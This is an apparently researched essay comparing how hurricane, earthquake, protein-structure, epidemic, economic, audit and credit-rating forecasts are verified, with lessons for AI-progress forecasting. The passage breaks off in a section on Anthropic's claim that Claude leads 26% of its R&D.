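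NHC also decides what happened. After a storm, its analysts go through all the available data and draw up a "best track" of the storm's position and strength. They deliberately smooth out brief wobbles, so the track can be five to ten miles from where the eye actually was. This makes little difference to a five-day forecast, but it is a noticeable part of the average 12-hour error, which was 20 nautical miles in 2025. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km.)

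The baseline for position is a simple model called CLIPER5. It knows how the storm is moving now and how past storms moved, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. NHC expresses skill as the percentage by which its own error is smaller. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, give these average errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles:

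| Hours ahead | NHC, 2025 | CLIPER5, 2025 | NHC's skill | NHC, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 63.5% | 34.3 |
| 48 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72.0% | 58.7 |
| 72 | 85.2 | 293.6 | 71.0% | 89.8 |
| 120 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63.1% | 185.4 |

Wind speed forecasts show why a baseline is useful. At 120 hours, NHC's average error was 20.4 knots in 2025, 50% more than in the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 90%, so the storms were much harder to predict than usual. NHC's skill rose from 32% to 46%, although the errors alone would have suggested that its forecasters were getting worse.

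Some critics argue that these baselines are poor measures of how hard a season is to forecast. NHC responds with an unpublished study of the 1990 to 2009 seasons, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in NHC's own errors at 24 hours but only 23% at 120 hours. This makes the baseline a fairly good guide to difficulty one day ahead but a weak one at five days.

NHC also has official accuracy targets, and in 2025 it missed both in the Atlantic. At 48 hours, the average position error was 53.4 nautical miles against a target of 52, and the average wind error was 13.7 knots against a target of 10. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the wind miss mainly to the large share of storms that strengthened very quickly. The baseline also did badly that year, which supports this explanation, although the explanation comes from NHC itself.

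NHC's probability forecasts are closer in form to most AI forecasts. For each area of disturbed weather, forecasters give the chance, in steps of 10%, that a tropical cyclone will form within two days and within seven. They made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but cyclones formed more often than forecast when the seven-day probability was 10–30%.

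The report also compares NHC's forecasts with those of other forecasters' models, using only cases where all of them made a forecast. In 2025, the first season in which NHC used AI models in its daily work, a Google DeepMind model did better than NHC's own forecasters at several ranges. Its average Atlantic position error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, compared with 81.4 for NHC. At 120 hours, NHC's average error was slightly smaller than the model's in the Atlantic (168.5 nautical miles compared with 173.1) but larger in the eastern Pacific (111.9 compared with 87.3). NHC published these results even though some were unfavourable to it. They cover only one season, and the model was not available for the first few storms.

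The National Hurricane Center (NHC) includes models that do badly in its report. The version of the main US global model that NHC tested had an average error of 362 nautical miles at 120 hours, more than twice NHC's own. Before each season, NHC reviews which models to include in the averages that its forecasters consult. It also uses its past errors to draw the cone on its storm maps. Each circle in the cone is large enough to contain two-thirds of NHC's errors over the previous five years, and for 2026 NHC shrank most of the Atlantic circles by up to 8%. Outsiders can check the figures because NHC's *Forecast Verification* (2026) includes a file of individual Atlantic errors back to 1970.

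### Earthquakes

Seismologists forecast how many earthquakes to expect in each place, because they cannot say when the next large one will come. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of researchers, organises prospective tests of these forecasts. Its largest test covered California from August 2007 to August 2018.

*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how research groups from Italy, California, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Japan submitted code instead of earthquake forecasts to a testing centre in California. Staff there installed each program, checked that it was stable, and ran it every day without its developers. This prevented modellers from adjusting a forecast after a bad week or skipping a day that looked difficult.

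Every program produced a file in the same format, which divided California into squares of 0.1 degrees and earthquakes into steps of 0.1 in magnitude, starting at 3.95. For each combination of square and magnitude step, the file gave the number of earthquakes expected in the 24 hours from midnight. The programs could use only data on earthquakes that had already happened. Those data and the outcomes both came from the public catalogue of the Advanced National Seismic System, which none of the competing groups controlled.

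The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) compared daily earthquake models with a baseline model that assumes earthquake rates never change. The baseline assigns higher risk near the sites of past earthquakes, and it had outperformed other constant-rate models over 15 years. For the comparison, CSEP used a logarithmic score, which is higher when a model gives a higher probability than the baseline to the grid squares where earthquakes occurred. CSEP also tested whether each model's forecasts were consistent with the number, locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes.

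*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment had produced 51,625 forecasts from 27 models, and that 597 earthquakes had been large enough to count. (A description of the same database from a year earlier lists 25 models and 571 earthquakes, and gives the start date as 2007 in some places and 2008 in others.) The paper concentrates on 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above.

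According to the abstract, about 95% of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes. That result depends on the version of the test, and only two of the 21 models passed the older one. The older version assumes that earthquakes follow a Poisson distribution, which suits events that occur independently. One model expected 678 earthquakes over the 11 years, and 579 occurred. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 678 has a 95% range of roughly 627 to 729, so the model fails the older version.

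Earthquakes set off aftershocks, so they are not independent, and their total can vary much more than a Poisson distribution allows. When Bayona and colleagues used a distribution with a wider spread, 20 of the 21 models passed. The wider distribution is more realistic but also easier to satisfy, so passing is weaker evidence that a model was accurate. Nine of the models came within 20% of the actual number of earthquakes. CSEP had fixed the forecasts in advance, but this did not settle which test was right. Bayona and colleagues published both results.

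Fifteen of the 21 models were consistent with the observed locations of earthquakes. All the available models underestimated the number of earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began, including the one that followed the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in 2010. The models made their forecasts at midnight, so they could not account for a large earthquake later that day. Their forecasts remained too low for two days after El Mayor–Cucapah. In the two weeks after the other large events, more than 80% of the models matched the daily counts.

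The newer models generally improved on the baseline by more than the older ones did, which suggests that earthquake forecasting is improving. But in the summer and autumn of 2012, when a swarm of earthquakes struck near Brawley in southern California, even the best daily models had no statistically significant advantage over the baseline. That period included only 27 earthquakes, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

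CSEP does not remove models that perform poorly, but it makes their results public. One model did worse than the baseline in several periods. A related model produced a rate of larger earthquakes about 4,600 times as high as its developers had reported, and Bayona and colleagues recommend checking the code of both. Running programs automatically prevents tampering, but a faulty program can go on producing forecasts until somebody looks at the results. Even STEP, the model that did best at first, stopped running in January 2013 because its version of the software had become obsolete, and a rewritten version replaced it.

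The full evaluation appeared eight years after the last forecast, which would be too long a wait for AI forecasters. By comparison, the National Hurricane Center published its report on the 2025 season in March 2026.

CSEP also ran experiments in Italy, where researchers agreed on data sources, rules and formats in 2010 and then waited ten years. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues found that the models' ranking was stable over time. The best ones used more than a century of earthquake records and included information about faults. None adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

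CSEP keeps the original forecasts, so other researchers can re-evaluate them with better methods. Brehmer and colleagues (2024) did this for Italian forecasts in *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* and found that several models were poorly calibrated. Their methods also work for forecasts that don't assume a Poisson distribution.

### Protein structures

A protein's three-dimensional shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can measure the shape in a laboratory, which is often slow, or predict it from the protein's sequence of building blocks. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested such predictions every two years since 1994.

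Anyone can take part in CASP. In 2024, more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 predicted structures for more than 150 targets. In the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers released targets from late April to the end of July. Teams submitted structures in a standard format, either through a web form or directly from their software. Under the CASP17 rules, a team could usually submit up to five structures for each target.

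CASP gets its outcome data from laboratories that have just measured a protein's structure or expect to do so soon. It publishes only the sequence, and its call for targets asks the laboratories to block public access to any information about the structure. This secrecy keeps the answers out of prediction systems' training data, where answers to AI benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified have ended up. The answers could still leak, because the laboratories' staff know the structures.

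Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) names the assessors for each category and bars them from entering predictions in the parts they judge. Participants may not contact them directly. The assessors can introduce new measures, but they also apply the previous round's measures where possible, so that readers can distinguish progress from a change in scoring. The scientific advisory board is less independent, because it includes John Jumper of Google DeepMind and David Baker, whose own groups develop prediction methods.

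CASP assessors compare new predictions with those from earlier rounds and with the accuracy of laboratory measurements, rather than with a single baseline like CLIPER5. For some targets in 2026, the organisers also gave all teams a large set of structures made with software based on DeepMind's AlphaFold. Teams could use these as a starting point, and a method that did no better than these structures would have added little.

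AlphaFold's best-known result came in the 2020 round of CASP, when DeepMind's system had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on a standard measure of how much of a predicted protein chain lies close to its true position. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, called the improvement "just astonishing" in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. Many biologists accepted the result quickly, and they had good reason to, because DeepMind had not chosen the targets, seen the answers or calculated the score. AI companies rarely meet all three conditions when they announce benchmark results.

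After this success, AI still could not predict every biological structure. Accuracy for complexes of several proteins rose sharply in 2022, but the 2024 results suggested that progress had levelled off. The 2024 round and a later contest on the website Kaggle showed that deep learning systems were usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA and DNA structures, although some researchers had claimed that deep learning had solved the problem. Both kinds of method failed badly when there was no similar known structure to work from.

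CASP changes its prediction targets as the easier ones are solved. In 2026 it focused on areas where deep learning still does poorly, such as antibodies attached to their targets and drug-like molecules attached to proteins. This keeps the test difficult, but it also means that average scores from different rounds are not directly comparable.

CASP publishes all predictions, including poor ones. It invites the teams with the most accurate structures or the most interesting methods to speak at its conference, but only if they submit a description of their method. The results of the 2026 round were due about three months after the last predictions, on the day before the conference opened on 30 November.

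The programme's funding is less secure than its reputation might suggest. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences gave it a grant of $638,990 for the 2024 financial year, under a project that ran until 31 May 2025, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. CASP still held its 2026 round, and its website still names the institute as its sponsor, but this does not show how much money CASP has now or how long it will last. At the 2024 rate, a two-year round costs the institute about $1.3 million, a small amount by AI companies' standards. The laboratories that measure the structures pay for most of the outcome data from their own research budgets.

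### Influenza and COVID-19

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, a forecasting contest for seasonal influenza, since 2013. In April 2020 a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a similar project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, in partnership with the CDC. More than 90 groups from universities, companies and elsewhere contributed to it.

Every week, each team uploaded a file in a common format. Teams forecast COVID-19 deaths for each of the next four weeks in the states they had chosen. The forecast for each week in each state consisted of 23 numbers: a median and the ends of eleven ranges, from very narrow to very wide. The hub's software checked the format. The files went into a public archive that recorded when each arrived, so a team could not change an old forecast unnoticed.

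The hub checked forecasts of deaths against data from Johns Hopkins University, which collected figures from health departments until March 2023. FluSight now uses the number of influenza patients that hospitals report admitting. Neither source depends on the forecasters, but both have weaknesses. States sometimes reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week, which could make a sensible forecast look wrong. Hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions between May and November 2024, because a federal requirement had lapsed.

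The baseline forecast for each coming week is the latest reported figure, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. The hubs use the weighted interval score to compare each team's forecasts with this baseline. FluSight's earlier scoring rule gave credit for near misses, but in 2019 the statistician Johannes Bracher showed that it did not always reward honest forecasts. FluSight then went back to an ordinary logarithmic score and later adopted the interval score.

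The hubs also combine the teams' forecasts into one, called an ensemble. For most of the pandemic, the COVID-19 hub took the median of the teams' answers for each of the 23 numbers. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022), Estee Cramer and colleagues found that the ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecast of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. About two-thirds of the 27 individual models beat the baseline, which assumed that next week would be like this one.

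In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues (2024) found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. A health department could have done better by following a model that outranked the ensemble, but only if it had known at the start of the season which one to choose.

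The forecasts did worst when the epidemic changed direction or speed. In *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024), Velma Lopez and colleagues looked at 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, the 95% ranges contained the outcome less than half the time.

Most models rely heavily on recent data, so they tend to predict a new wave only after cases have begun to rise. Taking the median of the teams' forecasts can delay the warning further. If three of seven teams expect a wave and predict 2,000 cases next week, while the other four predict 1,000, the median is 1,000, the same as if no team had expected a wave. In ordinary weeks the median is useful because a few absurd forecasts barely affect it. The hubs can therefore leave poor performers in the ensemble without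 much harm, and they keep every team's forecasts in the archive.

The median AI forecasts that expert panels and platforms report have the same weakness. If a minority of panellists correctly expect a sudden jump, their view may not affect the median. Organisers can reduce the problem by publishing the whole spread of answers.

### What AI forecasting could borrow

AI forecasters could copy CSEP's California experiment fairly directly for short-range questions. Modellers would submit their code to a testing centre, which would run it every month on the latest public benchmark data and save the forecasts. The centre would do the same with a simple trend line. The rival curves for time horizons would be obvious first models to test.

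The main difficulty in testing AI forecasts this way is that there are few outcomes to test them against. California had 597 earthquakes that counted towards its test, while Costa's audit of public data found only 26 AI systems with a METR time horizon. A testing centre could add other benchmarks, but their scores tend to rise together, much as earthquakes come in clusters, so each would add less independent evidence.

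CASP's design could produce results even faster. When METR or the AI Security Institute has tested an unreleased model, it could announce that it has a score, collect forecasts for two weeks, and then publish the score. The forecasters would need a description of the model, which the developer might not want to give, and the developer's employees could not take part. The test would also be limited to measuring how well people understand existing systems, and someone who is very good at guessing a finished model's score could still be unable to predict what models will do in 2030.

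A forecast for 2030 can't be tested blind, because nobody yet knows the outcome that would have to be hidden from the forecasters. It can be tested prospectively, but only by waiting until 2030. Other fields give little reason to expect short-range accuracy to hold at longer ranges. Cramer and colleagues found that errors in COVID-19 forecasts were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. The National Hurricane Center doesn't issue storm track forecasts beyond five days, although it has decades of data and the physical system is well understood.

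The table shows which conditions hold in each field. "Short-range" means up to about a year ahead, and "long-range" means more than three years.

| Forecasts | Frequent outcomes | Neutral outcome data | Standard format | Baseline | Steady funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Yes | Partly: NHC draws up the best track itself | Yes | Yes: CLIPER5 | Yes: a government service |
| Earthquakes | Partly: large ones are rare | Yes: a national catalogue | Yes | Yes: constant earthquake rates | Unclear: the daily California runs ended in 2018 |
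| Protein structures | Yes | Yes: outside laboratories and assessors | Yes | Partly: earlier rounds and AlphaFold-based structures | Unclear since May 2025 |
| Epidemics | Partly: weekly figures, but few waves | Mostly: health departments and hospitals, with gaps | Yes | Yes: no change from the latest week | Partly: depends on the CDC |
| Short-range AI | Partly: many scores, but they rise together | Partly: testers often need developers' cooperation | Partly: each tournament has its own | Partly: trend lines exist, but organisers rarely fix one in advance | Partly: mostly grants and donations |
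| Long-range AI | No | No: many questions depend on a panel's opinion | No: definitions of AGI differ | Partly: plausible trend lines diverge widely | No: the main expert panel has plans only to 2028 |

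## How economic forecasts and financial projections are checked

Economic forecasts resemble AI forecasts, and differ from weather forecasts, because people can act on them and change the result. For example, a government that sees a forecast of high borrowing may raise taxes. Even so, several official forecasters regularly explain their errors in public, and one is legally required to. Auditors and regulators have also developed ways to check projections by companies that benefit from optimistic ones.

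### Official forecasters that examine their own errors

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the government's official forecasts of the economy and public finances. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires it to check its past forecasts against what happened at least once a year. In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how accurate the government thought these forecasts were. Livermore (2026), answering for the Treasury in *Office for Budget Responsibility*, pointed to the OBR's own annual report.

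The latest of these, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), examines three forecasts of government borrowing in the 2024–25 financial year. The figures are in billions of pounds:

| Date of forecast | Forecast borrowing | Actual borrowing | Spending above forecast | Receipts above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (central scenario) | 116.0 | 151.9 | 215.8 | 179.8 |
| March 2023 | 85.4 | 151.9 | 101.4 | 35.0 |
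| March 2024 | 87.2 | 151.9 | 64.2 | −0.4 |

The oldest forecast, from July 2020, came closest, but mostly by luck. High inflation pushed both spending and receipts far above its figures, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. An AI forecaster could get a date right in the same way, by overestimating both the growth of computing power and how much of it a capability requires. A useful evaluation therefore has to check the parts of a forecast as well as the total.

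The OBR must assume that the government will stick to its stated policies, so it calls the effect of a later policy change a "difference", not an "error". It uses "error" for mistakes it would have corrected before publication if it had noticed them. The distinction is fair, but it means the OBR classifies its own forecast misses. The OBR also chose to focus on the July 2020 scenario instead of its official March 2020 forecast, which came out just before the first lockdown, and put the comparison for the official forecast in supplementary tables.

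Explaining an error can be much harder than measuring it. In October 2024 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that the economy would grow by 2% in 2025, partly because a large increase in government spending would raise demand. Some critics thought it had underestimated this boost. Growth was only 1.4%, and the OBR concluded that the critics were probably wrong, since a larger boost should have produced more growth. But US trade policy or higher energy prices could have lowered growth and hidden a larger boost. The OBR accepts that one year of data is not enough to answer the question and plans to return to it.

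The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes similar evaluations. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection overestimated the federal deficit for the 2025 fiscal year by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average error of 1.1% in its past projections for the coming budget year. CBO's projections assume that current law stays in place, and this one did not anticipate the 2025 increase in tariffs. Excluding customs duties, the error falls to $95 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. CBO gives both figures, so readers can decide whether to make an allowance for the tariffs.

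CBO publishes a separate record of its economic forecasts, which goes back as far as 1976 and includes comparisons with forecasts from the administration and two surveys of private forecasters (CBO, 2025). It also attaches probabilities to some forecasts, such as a two-thirds chance that unemployment in 2026 will be between 3.9% and 5.4% (CBO, 2026). One year's outcome is little evidence of whether such ranges are well calibrated. If they are, about 20 outcomes in 30 independent years should fall inside them, but anything from 15 to 25 would be unsurprising.

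### The IMF's optimism about its own loans

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial difficulty and forecasts how their economies will perform under the loan programme. Since 2001 it has had an Independent Evaluation Office, which does not answer to the IMF's management. The office has its own budget, about 0.5% of the IMF's total, and can see almost all internal documents, according to its *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025).

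The office's 2021 paper *Growth and Adjustment Outcomes of IMF-Supported Programs* compared forecasts with outcomes for 114 programmes. The IMF's initial forecasts overestimated annual growth by an average of 1.3 percentage points in programmes with loans on ordinary terms and by half a point in those with subsidised loans to poorer countries. In a quarter of the programmes on ordinary terms, growth fell short of the forecast by more than 2.2 points a year. The forecasts assume that a government will carry out the whole programme, so part of the shortfall may be due to governments not doing so.

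*Experience with EA Program Design and Outcomes*, published by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office in 2024, found that forecasts were more optimistic in programmes with exceptionally large loans. These countries had harder problems, which may explain some of the difference. But IMF staff also had reasons to avoid gloomy forecasts. A lower growth forecast would have left a larger financing gap to fill with more lending or deeper cuts. It would also have made a country's debts look less sustainable, and the country might have had to restructure them before getting the loan. Some observers suspected that staff had "reverse engineered" their assessments to get programmes approved, though the office found no direct evidence of this.

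Incentives can also push two forecasts in opposite directions. In earlier work on large loans, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that growth forecasts were too optimistic while budget forecasts were too pessimistic. One possible reason is that a borrowing government must meet a deficit target but not a growth target, and a pessimistic budget forecast makes the deficit target easier to meet. An AI company could have similarly mixed incentives, because predicting that useful capabilities will arrive early attracts investors, and predicting that dangerous ones will arrive late postpones costly safeguards.

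Moises Schwartz, then the office's director, wrote in 2014 that the IMF did not always make full use of its procedures for learning from past forecasts. The 2024 evaluation found optimism in the forecasts, but only seven of the 38 programmes it covered began after his report came out, too few to show whether the forecasts had improved since then.

Management has to act on an evaluation office's recommendations, so the IMF's Executive Board periodically checks progress, most recently in the *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025). The office also covers much more than forecasting. The planned and ongoing evaluations listed in its *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2026) concern monetary policy advice, political economy, climate change and the debts of low-income countries.

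### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. In July 2023 the Bank commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He published the review in April 2024 with 12 recommendations, and the Bank promised to act on all of them, according to Scottish Financial News' *Ben Bernanke's review sparks major changes in Bank of England's operations*.

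Bernanke wanted the Bank to repair its forecasting software, data systems and models, and to explain risks more clearly. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) notes that he recommended dropping the "fan chart", which shows the range of possible outcomes as shaded bands around a central forecast. He preferred scenarios that show what the Bank might do if the economy took a different path. He also wanted less emphasis on the central forecast, which assumes interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. But he did not ask the Bank to publish its own interest rate forecast, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*.

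The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) responds to another recommendation, that staff should regularly identify large forecast errors and their sources. Staff compared the Bank's forecasts with three kinds of economic model and a survey of outside forecasters. They gave the models only the data available at the time of each forecast, which avoids one of the main problems with backtests. None of the alternatives would have been more accurate than the Bank's forecasts over the past decade.

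This shows that the Bank's forecasters were not unusually bad, but they could still have missed something that everyone else missed too. Comparisons between AI forecasters have the same weakness, because the best of them can still be badly wrong if experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimate progress.

The Bank's staff then reran forecasts from mid-2021 with later events included. Higher energy prices explained about half of the peak error in inflation, and other global factors explained most of the rest. The reruns did not fully explain why inflation then stayed high. The Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022, and it had overpredicted unemployment since 2015. Repeated errors in one direction are stronger evidence of a faulty model than a single large error after a war.

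The Bank of England has since changed how it models energy prices and how quickly interest rates affect the economy. It used to describe its published forecast as the "best collective judgement" of the committee that sets interest rates, and now describes it as a baseline that most of the committee considers reasonable. The Bank's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) includes simulations of alternative policies and a section on lessons from the evaluation.

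Outsiders can check the evaluation because the Bank has published its code. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) explains the methods and invites comments. Outsiders can examine, for example, which official figures the Bank compares its forecasts with. Its forecasts of GDP growth look better against the first published figures than against later revisions, which include more information. AI forecasts can have the same problem when METR revises a time horizon.

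The Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, argues in the evaluation's foreword that a forecast should be judged more by whether it helps the committee set good policy than by its accuracy. That is a sensible standard for a central bank, and defenders of AI scenarios could make a similar argument. But outsiders can measure error more easily than usefulness, so the published errors are still important.

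### Individual records without names

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts from US economists every quarter since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which took over the survey in 1990, publishes each person's answers under an identification number. It separately lists the participants who agree to be named, but does not reveal which number belongs to whom. Researchers can therefore track a forecaster's errors over time without knowing who the forecaster is.

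Anonymity makes it easier for economists to disagree with their employers' official forecasts. It may also reduce the temptation to make bold forecasts for attention or to stay close to the consensus for safety. Owen Lamont found that forecasters named in a *Business Week* survey moved further from the consensus as they got older and more established. Tom Stark of the Philadelphia Fed found no such pattern in an anonymous survey, which suggests that reputation influenced the named forecasts.

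Because the Philadelphia Fed identifies forecasters only by number in its published data, accurate forecasters get no public credit and inaccurate ones face no public criticism. Clients cannot use the data to choose an economist, and journalists cannot use it to check whether someone who predicts a recession on television has been right before. A number does not always refer to the same person, because when a forecaster changes jobs, the Fed has to decide whether the number should stay with the person or with the firm.

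An AI panel could use the same system to get franker answers from employees of AI companies, who might not want to contradict their chief executive's timeline in public. It would have to be careful with written explanations, since colleagues might recognise a distinctive argument. It would also need a private list of identities, so that nobody could abandon a bad record and return under a new number.

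### An auditor's opinion on the future

A company that needs lenders or investors to believe a projection can hire an accountant to examine it under ISAE 3400, an international standard for examining prospective financial information. For example, a firm that sells an AI coding tool and wants a loan might project that its customer base will grow by 5% a month, from 1,000 to 1,796 in a year.

The examiner and the firm first agree on who will read the projection, what they will use it for and what period it covers. If the assumptions are clearly unrealistic, the examiner should refuse the job. The examiner must also separate the firm's best estimates from its hypothetical assumptions, such as that it will open an office in Japan. A hypothetical assumption need not be likely, but it must suit the projection's purpose, and readers must know it is hypothetical.

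Next the examiner looks for evidence for the firm's assumptions. If customer numbers have recently grown by 3% a month, the firm needs a good reason to expect 5%, such as signed contracts. At 3%, it would have only 1,426 customers after a year, about a fifth fewer than it projects. Under the standard, examiners pay particular attention to assumptions that strongly affect the result. They also redo the calculations, check that the accounting methods match those in the firm's past accounts, and make sure the firm discloses every important assumption. Management confirms in writing that it is responsible for the assumptions.

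The final report usually says that the examiner found nothing to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the projection. It also gives a stronger conclusion, a positive opinion that the firm has properly calculated and presented the projection from those assumptions. The report warns that actual results are likely to differ from the projection, possibly by a large amount, and the examiner does not vouch for the figure of 1,796 customers. If the assumptions are unreasonable, the examiner must say so in an adverse opinion or withdraw.

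Some governments get a similar check on their projections. The National Audit Office of Lithuania decides whether to endorse the finance ministry's economic projections by comparing them with its own. In one assessment, every projection fell within the central 40% of the range that the audit office considered possible. This is a fairly strict test of whether the two institutions agree, but they could both be wrong. The audit office warns that its ranges are based on past forecast errors and may not fully reflect future uncertainty.

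### Legal protection for company forecasts

US law makes it hard for investors to sue a company just because its forecast was wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, which include revenue projections and plans for future products. The protection applies if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and includes meaningful warnings about what could make the result different. Even without adequate warnings, investors generally have to prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false or misleading.

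Congress wanted companies to share their expectations without fearing a lawsuit every time they missed a forecast. Some courts have held that adequate warnings protect a company even if its executives did not believe the forecast. An investor therefore cannot assume that executives believe a forecast that comes with a long list of warnings.

The protection has several limits. Standard warnings that could apply to any company are not enough, and a warning that a problem "could" arise may be misleading if it already has. The safe harbor does not cover claims about the present, such as "our system already does the work of an engineer". It also excludes initial public offerings and companies that do not yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, so a privately held AI company cannot rely on it when raising money. The safe harbor applies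 only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still take action over a misleading forecast.

The act does not require companies to update their forecasts. Unless another rule requires a correction, a company can leave a forecast on its website after learning that it is probably wrong. The act may encourage companies to publish more forecasts, but it does little to show which companies forecast well.

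### Performance tables for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The SEC requires registered agencies to publish separate annual statistics for each main class of borrower or security, showing how their ratings performed over one, three and ten years. For each period, an agency must take all the ratings in a class that were outstanding at the start and show what had happened to them by the end.

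Suppose an agency gave 200 companies a BBB rating three years ago. Of these, 150 still have the same rating, 30 have a different one, four have defaulted and 16 no longer have a rating. The default rate is 2%. The agency must keep the 16 in the table, which matters because some of them may have been in trouble. If all 16 later defaulted, the rate would be 10%.

The SEC prescribes the format and a minimum definition of default, so an agency can't improve its figures by choosing a narrower definition. Agencies must also publish the histories of individual ratings, after a delay of up to one or two years depending on who paid for the rating. Researchers can use these histories to calculate their own statistics.

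The tables show whether low-rated borrowers default more often than high-rated ones, but not whether the ratings are calibrated, because an agency does not normally attach a fixed probability to a rating such as BBB. A long record with one class of debt may also be weak evidence of how well an agency rates another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies had decades of experience with company bonds, yet they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

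### What AI forecasting could adopt

A duty to explain errors would be easiest for a government to impose on public bodies that publish AI forecasts. Funders could make it a condition of their grants. The duty would have to cover every forecast in a fixed period, because authors who grade themselves voluntarily can choose which forecasts to revisit. It would also need to include a duty to keep forecasting. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility must publish forecasts at least twice a year, so it cannot avoid embarrassing evaluations by keeping quiet or being vague.

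An outside review like Bernanke's could go deeper than titotal's critique of *AI 2027*, because the reviewer could interview staff and inspect unpublished work. A funder could commission such a review of an influential forecasting model, and the model's authors could promise in advance to answer each recommendation. The review would have to be quicker than Bernanke's, which took almost nine months.

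Assurance could start with how a forecast is prepared. An examiner would check that the code matches the written description, that the data are correct and that the graphs come from the model. These checks would probably have caught several of the faults in *AI 2027*, including the wrongly plotted curve. Some organisations that already audit AI companies might have the skills to do them.

An examiner would find it harder to give assurance over the assumptions behind a long-range forecast. Recent data can support a doubling time for the next year, but there is little evidence about whether it will last until 2030. The examiner could require the forecaster to label the longer-term assumption as hypothetical. Readers would then know that the forecast shows what follows if the trend continues, and that nobody has checked whether it will.

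Performance tables would suit AI forecasters who make many predictions. On 1 January, a forecaster would list every open forecast. One and three years later, a table would show how many had come true, failed, become impossible to settle or remained open, and how many the forecaster had revised. Kokotajlo's move from about 2027 to about 2030 would appear as a revision, much as a downgrade does in a rating agency's table. The table could also include Brier scores for forecasts with probabilities, which would test calibration.

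Rules like the SEC's for rating agencies would be hard to enforce on AI forecasters. Rating agencies accept the rules partly because registration makes their ratings more useful to clients, but anyone can publish an AI forecast without registering. A government department could still refuse to commission forecasts from anyone who doesn't supply a table. That would affect consultants and research groups, but not the chief executives of AI companies, whose forecasts often get more attention.

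## Audit bodies and AI developers' claims about progress

An accountant who examines a financial projection can ask to see the company's books. Forecasting how soon AI will speed up AI research requires equally private evidence, such as scores for unreleased models and records of how researchers use AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

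AI developers mostly decide which evidence to release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each made a claim about how much of their research AI was doing, and outsiders could not verify either claim.

### Claude's 26%

Anthropic said on 17 September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

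Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

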